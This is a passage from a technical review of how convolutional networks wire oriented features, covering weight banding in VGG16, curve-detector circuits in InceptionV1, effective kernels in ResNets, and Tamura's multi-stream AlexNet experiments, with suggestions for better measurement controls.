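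The stripes mean that the weights change from top to bottom but very little from left to right. A kernel's gradient angle is 90° if its largest weights are in the top row and −90° if they are in the bottom row. Both angles lie on the vertical axis, which fits the thesis's plots of deep filters. Frija-Altarac notes that the final layers seem to converge on 90° and identifies this with weight banding. However, a kernel with its largest weights in the middle row is a bar and has no gradient angle, so gradients alone would miss part of the banding.

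Layers with banding can still have symmetric mean kernels like those Alsallakh and colleagues found, because opposite gradients cancel in the mean. These gradients add up in $R_k$, because doubling their angles makes them point in the same direction.

Petrov and colleagues found banding in InceptionV1 (a 2014 Google network), ResNet50 and VGG19 (a version of VGG16 with three more convolutional layers), but not in AlexNet. They suggest that banding preserves information about vertical position that would otherwise be lost when the network pools over the image. Many networks end with global average pooling, which replaces each channel with its average over all positions. AlexNet has no such step, and its first fully connected layer can treat each position differently.

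To test this, they trained a simplified network on ImageNet with six groups of convolutions and global average pooling at the end, then changed one thing at a time:

| Change to the simplified network | Result |
|---|---|
| None | horizontal bands in the last layer and usually in the two layers before it |
| All training images rotated by 90° | vertical bands in the last layer |
| No global average pooling | no bands in the last layer |
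| Averaging along each row only, which keeps vertical position | no clear bands in the last layer, but clear bands in the layer before |

Rotating the images shows that the direction of the bands comes from the photographs. Upright photographs differ systematically from top to bottom, for example with sky above ground, but much less from left to right. Removing global average pooling supports the idea that banding makes up for lost position, although the test is not perfectly clean because the fully connected layer then had 49 times as many parameters and the network overfitted. Petrov and colleagues were surprised that bands remained when they averaged only along rows, since that network still had information about vertical position.

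They then retrained InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 with the same two changes. Rotating the training images rotated the bands in all three networks. Removing the pooling step before the fully connected layers eliminated the bands in InceptionV1 and ResNet50, but not in VGG19. The pooling explanation doesn't fit VGG networks well, because they don't use global average pooling. Their last pooling step only halves the width and height of the map, and the fully connected layers still receive each remaining position separately. It is therefore unclear why VGG networks develop bands, but the rotation experiment shows that the bands in VGG19 depend on the orientation of the training images.

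Banding makes the last pairs of layers in VGG16 the most likely to match by chance. If $R_f$ and $R_k$ are both 0.8 and both layers favour the vertical axis, chance alone gives an $S$ of 0.64. Both layers have to favour that axis strongly for chance to produce a high $S$, since an $R_f$ of 0.1 and an $R_k$ of 0.8 give only 0.08.

How much this affects 10→11, the deep pair in the main text of the thesis, depends on where banding begins. If banding covers the last three convolutional layers, as it usually did in the simplified network, it starts in layer 11. Both layers in the pairs 11→12 and 12→13 would then have a shared axis, but in 10→11 only layer 11 would. The thesis gives no figures for how strongly each layer favours the vertical, so we can't tell whether layer 10 already does. Calculating $R_f$ and $R_k$ for every layer would show whether it does.

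In a banded pair, the most useful filters are the few in the earlier layer whose axes are far from vertical. If the kernels applied to their outputs align with those axes, a shared bias toward vertical can't explain the match. If those kernels stay vertical, the peak in the histogram is weak evidence about how the two layers are connected.

### A checklist for repeating the measurement

1. Run at least 1,000 shuffles for each pair of layers, and report how many give an $S$ at least as high as the real network. Reassign whole filters, so that all the kernels reading one channel stay together. Shuffling kernels individually would make the chance values vary too little and weak alignment look significant.

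2. Report $S$ and its shuffled average for every pair, both weighted by gradient length and unweighted. A significance test alone is not enough, because a layer with hundreds of filters can make a very small effect significant.

3. Base the uncertainty on the number of filters rather than the number of kernels. All the kernels that read one channel are compared with the same axis, and the kernels within a filter also tend to share an axis, so they are not independent. For $n$ independent comparisons with random angles and equal weights, the standard error of $S$ is about $0.71/\sqrt n$. In the pair 1→2, this gives 0.011 if we count all 4,096 kernels, but 0.088 if we count the 64 filters in layer 1. An $S$ of 0.05 would look like a clear effect in one case and like noise in the other. Repeatedly resampling the filters of both layers gives a more exact range.

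4. Train several networks from different random starting weights, and treat each network as one observation. The thesis uses a single set of pretrained weights, so its histograms can't show how much the alignment varies between training runs. Henderson and Serences trained four copies of VGG16 for each of their image rotations, which would be a reasonable minimum here too.

5. Train on rotated images, and choose the rotation to suit the question. Rotating every image by the same angle should turn the favoured axis in both layers, which leaves the differences between them unchanged. This shows whether the axis comes from the images, but not whether the wiring is matched. Rotating each image by a different random angle, behind a circular mask that hides its borders, removes the favoured axis from the training data. If $R_f$ and $R_k$ then fall close to zero and the peaks remain, a shared axis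 cannot be the cause.

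## How oriented features excite and inhibit later features in InceptionV1

Identifying like-to-like weighting requires the sign of each weight and the preferred orientations of the two units it connects, so the VGG16 histograms cannot show it. A team at OpenAI collected this information for parts of InceptionV1 and published the results in the online journal Distill in 2020 and 2021. They studied curve detectors most closely, and found that these units are excited by earlier curve detectors at similar angles and inhibited by earlier detectors for curves facing the opposite way. The evidence is detailed, but it covers only ten units in one layer, and many of their neighbours need inputs at several different angles.

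### From a unit to a circuit

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) first work out what a unit detects using feature visualisation, which adjusts an image step by step until it activates the unit as strongly as possible. They then check the result against photographs that activate the unit to different degrees, and against drawings that vary one property at a time. They also rotate photographs that activate one unit to see whether another starts responding as the first stops. Units that detect the same shape at different angles form a family, which the team sorts by angle.

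The team then lays out the weights from one family to another. In the layers with curve detectors, a 1×1 convolution reduces the number of channels before a 5×5 convolution. The team multiplies the two sets of weights to get a single 5×5 kernel from each earlier unit to each later one. Like the composed weights described earlier, these kernels leave out the ReLU between the two convolutions, so some of the apparent excitation may be absent in the real network.

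### Ten curve detectors

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten of the 480 units in mixed3b, the last of the five layers they call early vision. Each of these units prefers curves at one angle, with a radius of around 60 pixels. Curve angles span the full 360°.

Most of the detailed tests concern unit 379. Its value before ReLU averages about −200, and it fires in only 11% of cases. Without seeing the activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves (more than 45° from the preferred angle) and images without a curve. When the unit fired strongly, the image almost always contained a curve at its preferred angle. Opposing curves produced the most negative values.

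However, strong responses are rare, and most images that activate the unit do so weakly and contain no obvious curve. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each response by its size, and found that curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the unit's total output. They attributed the rest to misfires and to faint curves that the labelling missed. The term "curve detector" therefore describes the unit's strongest responses better than its typical ones.

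When the team rotated photographs, each of the ten units had a bell-shaped tuning curve, and together the tuning curves covered most of the circle. Drawings of curves produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference, but barely visible changes in a drawing's angle or curvature could change the response by several standard deviations. A tuning curve based on one drawing per angle could therefore be misleading, so averaging over several radii is safer.

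### How the network builds them

The path from pixels to curves runs through all five layers:

| Layer | Main oriented units on the path |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gabor filters, which detect edges at an exact position |
| 2 | complex Gabors, which tolerate small shifts and either side being dark |
| 3 | lines and very small curves |
| 4 (mixed3a) | early curves |
| 5 (mixed3b) | full curves |

The second layer has the simplest case of like-to-like weighting. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that a complex Gabor has positive weights from several first-layer filters at similar angles, including pairs that are negatives of each other. This layer is a 1×1 convolution, so it cannot align inputs from different positions.

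Between the fourth and fifth layers, position matters as well. The kernel connecting an early curve detector to a full curve detector at the same angle has positive weights along the curve and small negative or zero weights around it. At each point along the curve, the full detector adds up evidence for a shorter curve with the same tangent. If the angles differ slightly, the positive weights are often larger towards the end of the curve where the two match better. If the early curve faces the opposite way, the weights along the curve are negative.

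The VGG16 method would largely miss this wiring because these kernels are gently curved bars with little or no gradient, so they would add little to the peaks in Frija-Altarac's histograms. They are still among the clearest known examples of like-to-like weighting.

To check their account, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) wrote a curve-detecting network by hand in *Curve Circuits*, setting every weight by the rules they had inferred rather than copying the trained values. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but because many of its units are rotated copies, there is about 50 times less to explain. On drawn curves, the handwritten units approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and angles, though the handwritten network does not handle colour and texture as the trained one does. The test shows that the rules are enough to detect drawn curves, but it doesn't rule out that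 the trained units also use other inputs, particularly in photographs.

### Why relative angle matters

If two families each consist of rotated copies of one feature, rotating both ends of a connection should leave its weight the same. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, write this as

$$W_{a\to b} = W_{T(a)\to T(b)},$$

where $a$ is an earlier unit, $b$ is a later one and $T$ is a transformation such as a rotation. If we rotate both units until the earlier one is at 0°, the weight depends only on the difference between their angles. The pattern inside the 5×5 kernel turns too, so a connection that runs left to right for one pair runs bottom to top for a pair rotated by 90°.

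Olah and colleagues illustrate this with four curve detectors in each layer, oriented 90° apart. Early curve detectors excite the full curve detectors at the same angle and inhibit the others. The numbers below are invented but follow that pattern, and each represents the sum of all the weights in one kernel.

| | Full curve at 0° | Full curve at 90° | Full curve at 180° | Full curve at 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
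| **Early curve at 0°** | 4 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| **Early curve at 90°** | −1 | 4 | −1 | −2 |
| **Early curve at 180°** | −2 | −1 | 4 | −1 |
| **Early curve at 270°** | −1 | −2 | −1 | 4 |

Each row is the row above moved one place to the right, so the first row determines the whole table.

Cammarata and colleagues found that early curve detectors also respond weakly to curves turned by 180°, while the full curve detectors do not. They call these weak responses echoes, and the negative weights help explain why the full detectors lack them. For example, a curve at 0° might produce a response of 1 in the early detector at 0°, an echo of 0.3 in the one at 180° and nothing in the other two. The full detector at 0° would then receive 4 × 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 3.4. The one at 180° would receive 4 × 0.3 − 2 × 1 = −0.8, which ReLU sets to zero. With the positive weights alone, it would receive 1.2 and the echo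 would remain.

The table also shows why the choice between 180° and 360° matters. If we treated curves at 0° and 180° as having the same orientation, the average weight between curves on the same axis would be (4 − 2)/2 = 1, and between perpendicular ones −1. The strong inhibition between opposing curves would vanish into the average. We can keep the two effects apart by writing the weight as a function of the angle difference δ:

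$$w(\delta) = w_0 + w_1\cos\delta + w_2\cos 2\delta.$$

Here $w_1$ measures the preference for inputs facing the same way, and $w_2$ measures the preference for inputs on the same axis, whichever way they face. In the example, $w_0 = 0$, $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = 1$. Lines look the same after a half turn, so only $w_0$ and $w_2$ apply to them.

In the trained network, the rule is only approximate. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that some families are missing members and that some units are wired slightly differently from the rest. A 5×5 grid also allows exact rotation only in steps of 90°. Rotated copies become less common in InceptionV1's middle layers, where mirror-image pairs are common instead, such as detectors for dog snouts facing left and right. This makes sense for a network trained on upright photographs, since a mirrored dog still looks like an ordinary dog, unlike an upside-down one.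 In the last layers, weight banding favours one absolute direction, so relative angle alone cannot describe the weights there.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect such patterns. In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) study networks whose output changes in a fixed way when the input is transformed, for instance by rotating when the input rotates. They prove that every layer of such a network must have a matching symmetry, apart from units that don't affect the output. The proof assumes that any two sets of weights that compute the same function differ only by simple changes, such as reordering the units. Whether this holds for ReLU networks is an open problem. InceptionV1 uses ReLU and is not fully symmetric under rotation, so the theorem makes its symmetric weights less surprising but doesn't imply them.

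### Features that need several angles

A network that only connected like to like would produce better and better detectors for the same edges. To detect a corner or a circle, it has to combine inputs at different angles. The Distill articles describe many such units in the early layers:

| Later unit | What excites it |
|---|---|
| Small circle | short edges arranged around a centre, each at right angles to the radius |
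| Diverging lines | short edges arranged around a centre, each pointing along the radius |
| Triangle | line detectors at several angles, some of them shifted to one side |
| Fur parting | fur textures that slant towards each other from the two sides |
| Line | a change of colour from one side of the line to the other |
| High-low frequency detector | fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other |

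The first two rows show that the same set of input angles can serve opposite purposes, depending on where each angle has to appear.

For example, a circle detector can take input from four earlier channels that detect curves bulging up, left, down and right. It has one weight of 1 for each channel, placed at the top of its 3×3 grid for curves that bulge up, on the left for those that bulge left, and so on. A small circle activates each channel at the position of its weight, so the sum is 4. If each weight is moved to the opposite side of the grid, the new unit responds to curves that bulge towards the centre, which the team calls an evolute, and the same circle gives a sum of 0.

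If we sum each kernel, as in the table of four curve angles, the circle detector and the evolute detector both have a total of 1 from every channel, so the totals cannot distinguish them. Neither unit has any like-to-like weighting, but both have strong spatial alignment. In both units, the kernel on the channel for curves that bulge up has a vertical gradient, at right angles to the horizontal tangent at the top of the curve. The match is exact if the earlier filter's dominant orientation is also at right angles to that tangent. The same is true of the other three kernels.

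Filter A in the first section had the same combination. So if the alignment in VGG16 is still present after a shuffle control, units that assemble closed shapes could explain part of it. These units would produce peaks at 0° and ±180° even if no unit gave extra positive weight to inputs with its own orientation.

High-low frequency detectors depart from the rule in another way. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes them as a family of units that respond to a transition from fine to coarse patterns in a particular direction. Their main inputs detect texture and have no preferred orientation for the detectors to match. Each detector's orientation comes entirely from the positions of its positive and negative weights, much as an oriented cell in Hubel and Wiesel's scheme gets its orientation from the positions of its inputs.

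Curve detectors also receive some excitation from edges perpendicular to the curve. Feature visualisations of these units contain short lines that stick out from the curve like the teeth of a comb. Cammarata and colleagues list several possible causes without choosing one. Such lines may be common in photographs, since wheels and clocks have them along their rims. They may also help the unit tell a single curve from a repeating texture. Lines parallel to the curve excite the unit when they lie on the curve but seem to weakly inhibit it when they lie alongside. Sorting inputs by angle alone would average these two effects.

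### Do the chosen families represent the network?

The ten curve detectors are about 2% of their layer. Olah and colleagues say they picked the four in their weight diagram for clean weights and even spacing. "An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" sorts 1,056 units into families but calls these "ad-hoc" and describes some as only categories of convenience. The researchers studied some units for months and others for a few minutes.

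The team responds to the charge of cherry-picking by saying that readers can check for themselves. In the online version of the overview, clicking on any unit shows its weights from the 50 earlier units with the strongest connections to it. This makes it hard to hide a counterexample, but it doesn't show how many units follow the pattern. It also leaves out most of the inputs, since a unit in mixed3b has 256 possible inputs. The team acknowledges in *Zoom In* that it cannot explain a long tail of small weights. Small weights can matter together, since 200 weights of 0.1 add up to the same total as 20 weights of 1.

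A stronger reply is that the account makes predictions that could fail. The handmade circuit was one test. For another, Olah and colleagues trained a new network on ImageNet and required half of its units to come in 16 rotated copies. Curve detectors and similar families should have reappeared if they were real features, and they did, along with detectors for boundaries and fur. The network classified images very poorly, so the result is better evidence that the families are real than that they are useful.

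Curve detectors also appear in other networks. *Zoom In* shows examples from AlexNet, VGG19 and a version of ResNet-50, though it calls the evidence anecdotal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found them in the second layer of a vision transformer, where each responded to a specific angle and together they covered the full range. These findings only concern what the units detect, so like-to-like weights would have to be checked separately in each network.

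Single units may also be the wrong basis for analysing connections, because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. If two connected units each respond to five things, the one weight between them represents 25 possible relationships. Later studies address this with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of features from a larger set, with only a few active at once. Each feature can draw on many units.

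Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same five layers. Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others filled gaps between their angles, which shows that the hand-picked family was incomplete. One unit that responds to curves at two very different angles split mainly into two single-curve features and a third that still responded to both. Stronger pressure towards sparsity weakened the third feature and strengthened the other two. Gorton presents these results as examples, not as a systematic survey. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also presents its results as examples and leaves a view of the whole network to future work.

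*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) groups related features automatically by training a crosscoder on rotated and reflected versions of the same images. The curve features it found in mixed3b matched themselves only after a full turn, and a line feature matched itself after a half turn, as expected from the feature families that people had grouped by hand.

In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, went further and let one feature occupy several dimensions. A single feature then responded to curves at every angle. They conclude that the separate detectors are fragments of one continuous representation. As a drawn curve turned through 360°, patterns that repeat once, twice and three times per turn accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation in this feature, or 89% in total. The first two are the same kinds of pattern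 as the terms $w_1$ and $w_2$ above, but here they describe activations, not weights. On this view, the choice of ten curve detectors matters less, because they all sample the same ring of angles.

These checks support the families, but they do not show how common like-to-like weighting is across a whole layer. Lindsay and Miller's experiment in VGG16 covered all channels, and its results were evidence against a strong effect. Both findings can hold if like-to-like weights are strong in a few families but not in most of the layer.

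A test on every unit in two consecutive layers would avoid hand-picking. It would measure each unit's preferred angle, over 360° for units that respond differently to a feature rotated by a half turn and over 180° for the rest. It would then average the signed weights between all pairs of units at each angle difference, fit $w_1$ and $w_2$, and repeat the fit after shuffling the preferred angles of the earlier units. The average should include small weights as well as large ones, because nobody has explained the small ones' part in the circuit. Weights near the centre of the kernel and weights near its edge should have separate averages, or the excitation along a curve and the inhibition beside it will cancel.

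## Measuring wiring in residual networks and networks with separate streams

The VGG16 procedure does not transfer directly to ResNet50, because ResNet50 mixes its channels and adds the output of earlier blocks between one 3×3 layer and the next. For this reason, Frija-Altarac measured alignment across layers only in VGG16. The thesis's plots of bipolar filters include ResNet50, but they show each filter separately, not its relation to the filters that supply its input. The abstract names both networks shortly before it describes alignment between consecutive kernels, so a reader could easily assume the alignment result covers ResNet50 too.

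### Why channel numbers stop working

Between consecutive 3×3 layers in the first group of ResNet50 blocks, one 1×1 convolution expands 64 channels to 256, and another reduces them back to 64. Channel 5 of the result can mix the outputs of all 64 earlier filters, and it has no special connection to filter 5. If we paired kernels with filters by channel number, the histogram could fail to show even perfectly matched wiring, and any peak would probably come from a shared axis.

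The 256 channels between blocks form the residual stream. Each block adds its own output to the stream, and the next block receives only the sum. *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2024) examines where each channel's content comes from in a smaller network. For each channel, Longon generated one image that strongly activates the block's input and another that strongly activates the block's own output, then divided the channel's final response to the first image by its response to the second. A high ratio means the input feature skips past the block, a low ratio means the block overwrites it, and a ratio near 1 means the channel responds to both.

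Blocks that halve the resolution mostly overwrote their channels. In the other blocks the ratios varied widely, except in the last one, where all were low. A kernel's input from a stream channel may therefore come from the last filter of the previous block, a filter several blocks back, or a mixture. Anyone measuring preferred orientations in these networks should record which signal they used. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) calls the three candidates In (the block's input), Pre (its output before the addition), and Post (the sum after ReLU).

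The mixture matters less if both sources have the same orientation. Longon found many channels that seem to combine a small version of a feature from the input with a larger version from the block, including some oriented cylinders. Longon tested size, not angle, but the same test with rotated images would show how often the two sources have the same orientation.

Batch normalisation also makes the raw norms misleading, and the remedy is to fold it into the weights. If it divides the output of filter $j$ by a spread $s_j$ recorded during training and multiplies it by a learned scale $\gamma_j$, the folded kernels are

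$$K'_{ij} = \frac{\gamma_j}{s_j}\,K_{ij}.$$

Suppose one filter has a norm of 10 and a spread of 20, another has a norm of 1 and a spread of 0.5, and both have a scale of 1. After folding, their norms are 0.5 and 2. The second filter is four times as strong as the first, although its raw norm is a tenth as large.

According to *To Fold or Not to Fold* (2022), folding works as long as no nonlinear step lies between the convolution and the normalisation. Standard ResNets meet this condition. Folding is harder in some variants that normalise the stream after the addition, where the signal comes from several layers at once.

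Folding doesn't change any kernel's gradient axis or the relative strength of the kernels within one filter, so a histogram weighted as in the thesis would stay the same. But it changes which filters rank in the top 10%, and it is essential before multiplying layers together. It also flips the sign of every weight in a filter whose $\gamma_j$ is negative. Weights in that filter that look excitatory before folding are really inhibitory, which would ruin a measurement of like-to-like weighting.

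### Using the 3×3 layers that connect directly

The simplest solution is to use ResNet18 or ResNet34 instead. Each of their blocks has two 3×3 layers with only normalisation and ReLU between them, so input channel $i$ of the second layer comes from filter $i$ of the first, as in VGG16. This gives 8 pairs of layers in ResNet18 and 16 in ResNet34. Each network has another pair at the start, because the first block's input is the pooled output of the network's first layer. That layer has 7×7 kernels, for which a wave fit is safer than the gradient angle.

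The VGG16 procedure and its shuffle control work on these pairs without changes. However, they leave out everything that passes from one block to the next, where the skip connections have their effect.

Comparing two layers that are not directly connected works as a quick check in VGG16 but not in residual networks, because channel 18 of the residual stream remains channel 18 from block to block. Kobayashi and Shouno show examples from ResNet34 of channels that respond to similar image patches at several depths, which they attribute to the skip connections. A match between distant layers could therefore be real, so only a shuffle can serve as the control.

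We could extend the measurement across blocks by keeping only the channels with a low ratio in Longon's test. A kernel's input from such a channel comes mostly from the last filter of the previous block, so the blocks that halve the resolution would be a good starting point. Longon also found that skipping channels tend to have smaller convolution weights and normalisation scales, so selecting filters with large folded norms should favour overwritten channels. However, the ratio depends on a single generated image for each feature, and older content could still affect the channel's response to photographs.

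### Multiplying through the 1×1 layers

For ResNet50, we can combine the layers between two 3×3 convolutions into one set of effective kernels. Let $u_{ic}$ be the weight from earlier filter $i$ to stream channel $c$, let $d_{cm}$ be the weight from $c$ to channel $m$ of the next 3×3 layer, and let $K_{mj}$ be the kernel with which later filter $j$ reads channel $m$, all after folding. The effective kernel from filter $i$ to filter $j$ is

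$$E_{ij} = \sum_m \Big(\sum_c u_{ic}\,d_{cm}\Big) K_{mj}.$$

The resulting kernel is still 3×3, because 1×1 layers only rescale and add channels. We can find its gradient angle as usual and compare that angle with the dominant orientation of filter $i$.

For example, let V and H again be the outputs of filters for vertical and horizontal edges, with dominant orientations of 0° and 90°. The first 1×1 layer writes V + H to one stream channel and V − H to another, and the second 1×1 layer copies these to channels 1 and 2. A filter in the next 3×3 layer has the two kernels in the first two rows below:

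| Kernel | Rows from top to bottom | Gradient angle |
|---|---|---|
| On channel 1 (V + H) | (0 1 2), (−1 0 1), (−2 −1 0) | 45° |
| On channel 2 (V − H) | (−2 −1 0), (−1 0 1), (0 1 2) | −45° |
| Effective kernel on V (sum of the two) | (−2 0 2), (−2 0 2), (−2 0 2) | 0° |
| Effective kernel on H (first minus second) | (2 2 2), (0 0 0), (−2 −2 −2) | 90° |

Pairing the channels by number, channel 1 with V and channel 2 with H, gives a difference of 45° for both pairs and an alignment index $S$ of 0. The correct $S$ is 1, because the effective kernels match their sources exactly.

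This calculation ignores ReLU. If only H is active, with a value of 1, the channel for V − H would be −1, but ReLU sets it to 0. The later filter then responds through channel 1 alone, as if it applied a 45° kernel to H. With this kernel in place of the 90° one, $S$ weighted by gradient length falls to about 0.59. But if earlier blocks have already set the V − H channel to 1, H lowers it to 0, so ReLU has no effect and the linear calculation is correct. Its accuracy therefore depends on what else the stream contains, which varies from image to image.

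*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) recommends this kind of multiplication to skip layers that compress many channels into a few, because single channels in those layers often respond to several unrelated things. It also reports a case of the cancellation described earlier. A boundary detector in InceptionV1 responds to a change from fine to coarse texture in either direction, so units two layers back that help drive it for one direction and suppress it for the other appear to have no influence.

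One way around this is to calculate the weights for a particular image. Navarrete Michelini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A Tour of Convolutional Networks Guided by Linear Interpreters*, record what every nonlinear unit does for one input and fix each unit in that state, which makes the whole network linear. The resulting weights are exact for that image, but they also depend on the position in the map, since ReLU may block a channel in one place and not in another. Averaging the kernels over many images could bring the cancellation back, so it is better to calculate $S$ for each image and average those values.

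The same formula also applies to blocks that are further apart. *Branch Specialization* (Voss and colleagues, 2021) points out that residual blocks also act partly as parallel branches, because each adds its output to a common sum. The longest group in ResNet50 has six blocks, which gives 15 pairs of 3×3 layers. For the more distant pairs, the formula covers only the path along the stream, not routes through the blocks in between.

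### Combining effective weights with responses

The test of like-to-like weighting suggested for InceptionV1 also works for two 3×3 layers of ResNet50. It averages the signed weights for each difference in preferred orientation. For ResNet50, the strength of the connection between two units is the sum of the nine weights in their effective kernel.

The preferred orientations reflect every skip connection and ReLU before the unit, but the strengths still depend on the linear approximation. The strengths also do not capture how weights are arranged within the kernel. Both effective kernels in the table sum to zero, so that filter would show no preference for either input, even though its spatial alignment is perfect.

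### The ResNet34 virtual filters

Kobayashi and Shouno report something close to like-to-like weighting in ResNet34. They trained the network on ImageNet, along with a copy that had no skip connections. They then took a down-sampling layer of ResNet34, which lies on a skip connection where the feature map shrinks, and calculated its virtual filters by adding up first-layer filters according to the largest weight in each later kernel. For one of these virtual filters, they sorted the first-layer filters by weight and concluded from the picture that similar filters had stronger connections. They compare this to the columns of the visual cortex, in which neighbouring neurons have similar preferences.

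The finding comes from looking at this one example. Kobayashi and Shouno report no similarity score, no count across other filters and no shuffled control, and they do not make the same comparison in the network without skip connections.

It is also unclear whether "similar" means similar to the virtual filter or to each other. Heavily weighted filters would almost automatically be similar to the virtual filter. If we add two unrelated filters of equal norm with weights of 3 and 1, the sum has a correlation of 0.95 with the first and 0.32 with the second, whatever the network has learned. Similarity among the most heavily weighted filters would be more informative, and one could test for it by comparing the average similarity within the top ten filters with that within ten filters chosen at random.

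Another difficulty is that several residual blocks lie between the first layer and the down-sampling layer. The method assumes that each channel still carries its first-layer feature, which the skip connections make plausible for some channels. But Kobayashi and Shouno found that 13 of the 64 channels were always zero after the first pooling step on the validation images. Adding noise to these channels raised the network's loss by about 1.27, so later layers use them. Kobayashi and Shouno suggest that these channels carry features unlike those of the first layer. For these channels, the virtual filter includes first-layer filters that contribute nothing to the real response.

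The comparison with columns is also loose. Columns are made of neighbouring cells, but channels have no neighbours, because we can reorder them without changing what the network computes. When an architecture divides its channels into groups, we can no longer reorder them freely.

### What separate streams add

In some networks, a filter can read only the channels in its own branch or stream, and training determines which features form in the same one. In the best-known example, AlexNet, the designers split the first two layers into two branches to train the network on two graphics processors. They found that black-and-white edge filters formed in one branch and colour filters in the other. *Branch Specialization* reports that the same separation of features recurs when AlexNet is retrained, in other architectures with two branches, and on a dataset of scenes.

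The curve detectors in InceptionV1 show the same kind of grouping. All 30 curve-related units in their layer are in one branch, which contains 96 of the layer's 480 units. If units fell into branches at random, the probability of this would be less than 1 in 10²⁰. That branch has larger kernels than the others, which may suit curves, but kernel size cannot be the whole explanation because the corresponding branch one layer earlier has the same kernel size and specialises in colour. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* gives further examples from five later layers.

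Voss and colleagues propose a feedback loop as the explanation. Once the first layer of a branch has a few edge filters, training favours second-layer filters that use edges, which makes more edge filters useful in the first layer. They expected traces of such grouping even without branches, so they looked for the main patterns in the absolute weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1. The largest pattern separated colour filters from black-and-white ones, and the second appeared to be spatial frequency. Neither was preferred orientation, so orientation is probably not the main factor in which first-layer filters connect to the same second-layer filters. It could still appear in smaller patterns, and absolute weights do not distinguish excitation from inhibition.

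*An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams* (Tamura, 2024) measured how reliable the split is. In 12 of 16 AlexNets with two fully separate streams, the first-layer streams differed significantly in colour selectivity, and in 10 they differed significantly in orientation selectivity. The size of the colour difference was unrelated to accuracy. One two-stream VGG11 and one two-stream ResNet26 also split, although Tamura judged the orientation of VGG11's 3×3 filters only by eye. Because the networks had just two streams, the study could not show whether filters also group by preferred angle.

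### Tamura's network with 32 streams

Tamura (2025), in *Acquisition of similar properties by filters in the same stream*, divided AlexNet much more finely:

| Layer | Streams | Filters per stream | Input to each filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 2 | the image |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 4 filters, from two streams |
| 3 | 8 | 48 | 24 filters, from two streams |
| 4 | 4 | 64 | 96 filters, from two streams |
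| 5 | 2 | 128 | 128 filters, from two streams |

Both filters in a first-layer stream receive the whole image in full colour, so the architecture doesn't force them to be alike. Tamura trained 16 of these networks on ImageNet from different random weights. The right category was among their top five guesses for 44% to 46% of the validation images, a lower share than for the original AlexNet.

Tamura calculated each first-layer filter's orientation selectivity and preferred orientation from its frequency spectrum, and its colour selectivity from the correlations between its red, green and blue weights. The orientation index is $L$ calculated with spectral amplitudes instead of responses. The printed formula subtracts this value from 1, which would give unselective filters the highest scores, but the reported values fit the version without the subtraction. Tamura compared preferred orientations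 only for pairs in which both filters had an index of at least 0.5.

In one stream, for example, both filters preferred nearly the same orientation (1.2° and 1.7°) and had indices of about 0.85. Their stripes were nearly opposite in phase, and their responses to 1,000 photographs had a correlation of −0.62. A pair like this could provide input to a second-layer unit that responds to a vertical edge whichever side is dark, like the complex Gabors in InceptionV1. Such opposite phases were not typical, though. In 15 of the 16 networks, filters in the same stream were no closer or further apart in phase than filters in different streams.

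To compare streams, Tamura defined a distance between filters. It is 0 if the two filters are in the same stream, 1 if their outputs first meet in the second layer, 2 if they first meet in the third, and so on up to 5 if they meet only in the fully connected layers.

| Property | Networks in which similarity varied with distance | Distances at which pairs were less alike than within a stream |
|---|---|---|
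| Strength of orientation selectivity | 16 of 16 | 2 to 5 |
| Strength of colour selectivity | 16 of 16 | 2 to 5 |
| Preferred orientation | 11 of 16 | 3 to 5 |
| Preferred hue | 8 of 16 | 2 to 5 |

The last column compares the networks' medians, treating each network as one observation. This is safer than testing within a network, where the 2,016 pairs are not independent because they share 64 filters. The comparison also controls for bias shared across a layer, because an excess of vertical filters would make distant pairs alike too. The evidence on preferred orientation is still weaker than the evidence on selectivity. In the network that Tamura describes in most detail, only five streams had two clearly oriented filters, and pairs within a stream were not significantly closer in preferred orientation than all other pairs taken together.

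Filters at distance 1, which belong to different streams but have the same targets in the second layer, were about as similar in all four properties as filters in the same stream. Tamura suggests that the shared targets may produce this similarity. The feedback loop that Voss and colleagues propose would have this effect.

Two further designs tested what the similarity depends on. In eight networks, the 32 streams stayed separate until the fully connected layers. Filters in the same stream were again more alike in all four properties (p = 0.0078, the lowest value this test can give for eight networks), so the effect does not require merging streams. However, these networks were less accurate, and many of their first-layer filters stayed flat. Another eight networks had merging streams but only a quarter as many filters. Pairs within a stream were then less alike in colour selectivity, preferred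 orientation and hue, and about as alike in orientation selectivity.

Tamura also silenced one first-layer stream at a time. In one network, this lowered accuracy by between 1 and 10 percentage points. Across the 16 networks, the loss tended to be larger when the stream's two filters were similarly selective for orientation (average correlation −0.27 between the difference in selectivity and the loss) or for colour (−0.34). One possible reason is that silencing a stream does more damage when both of its filters are well developed than when only one is. Similarity in preferred orientation had no consistent effect (average correlation 0.08 in the 12 networks with enough oriented pairs), but with only about five pairs per network, only a strong relationship would be detectable.

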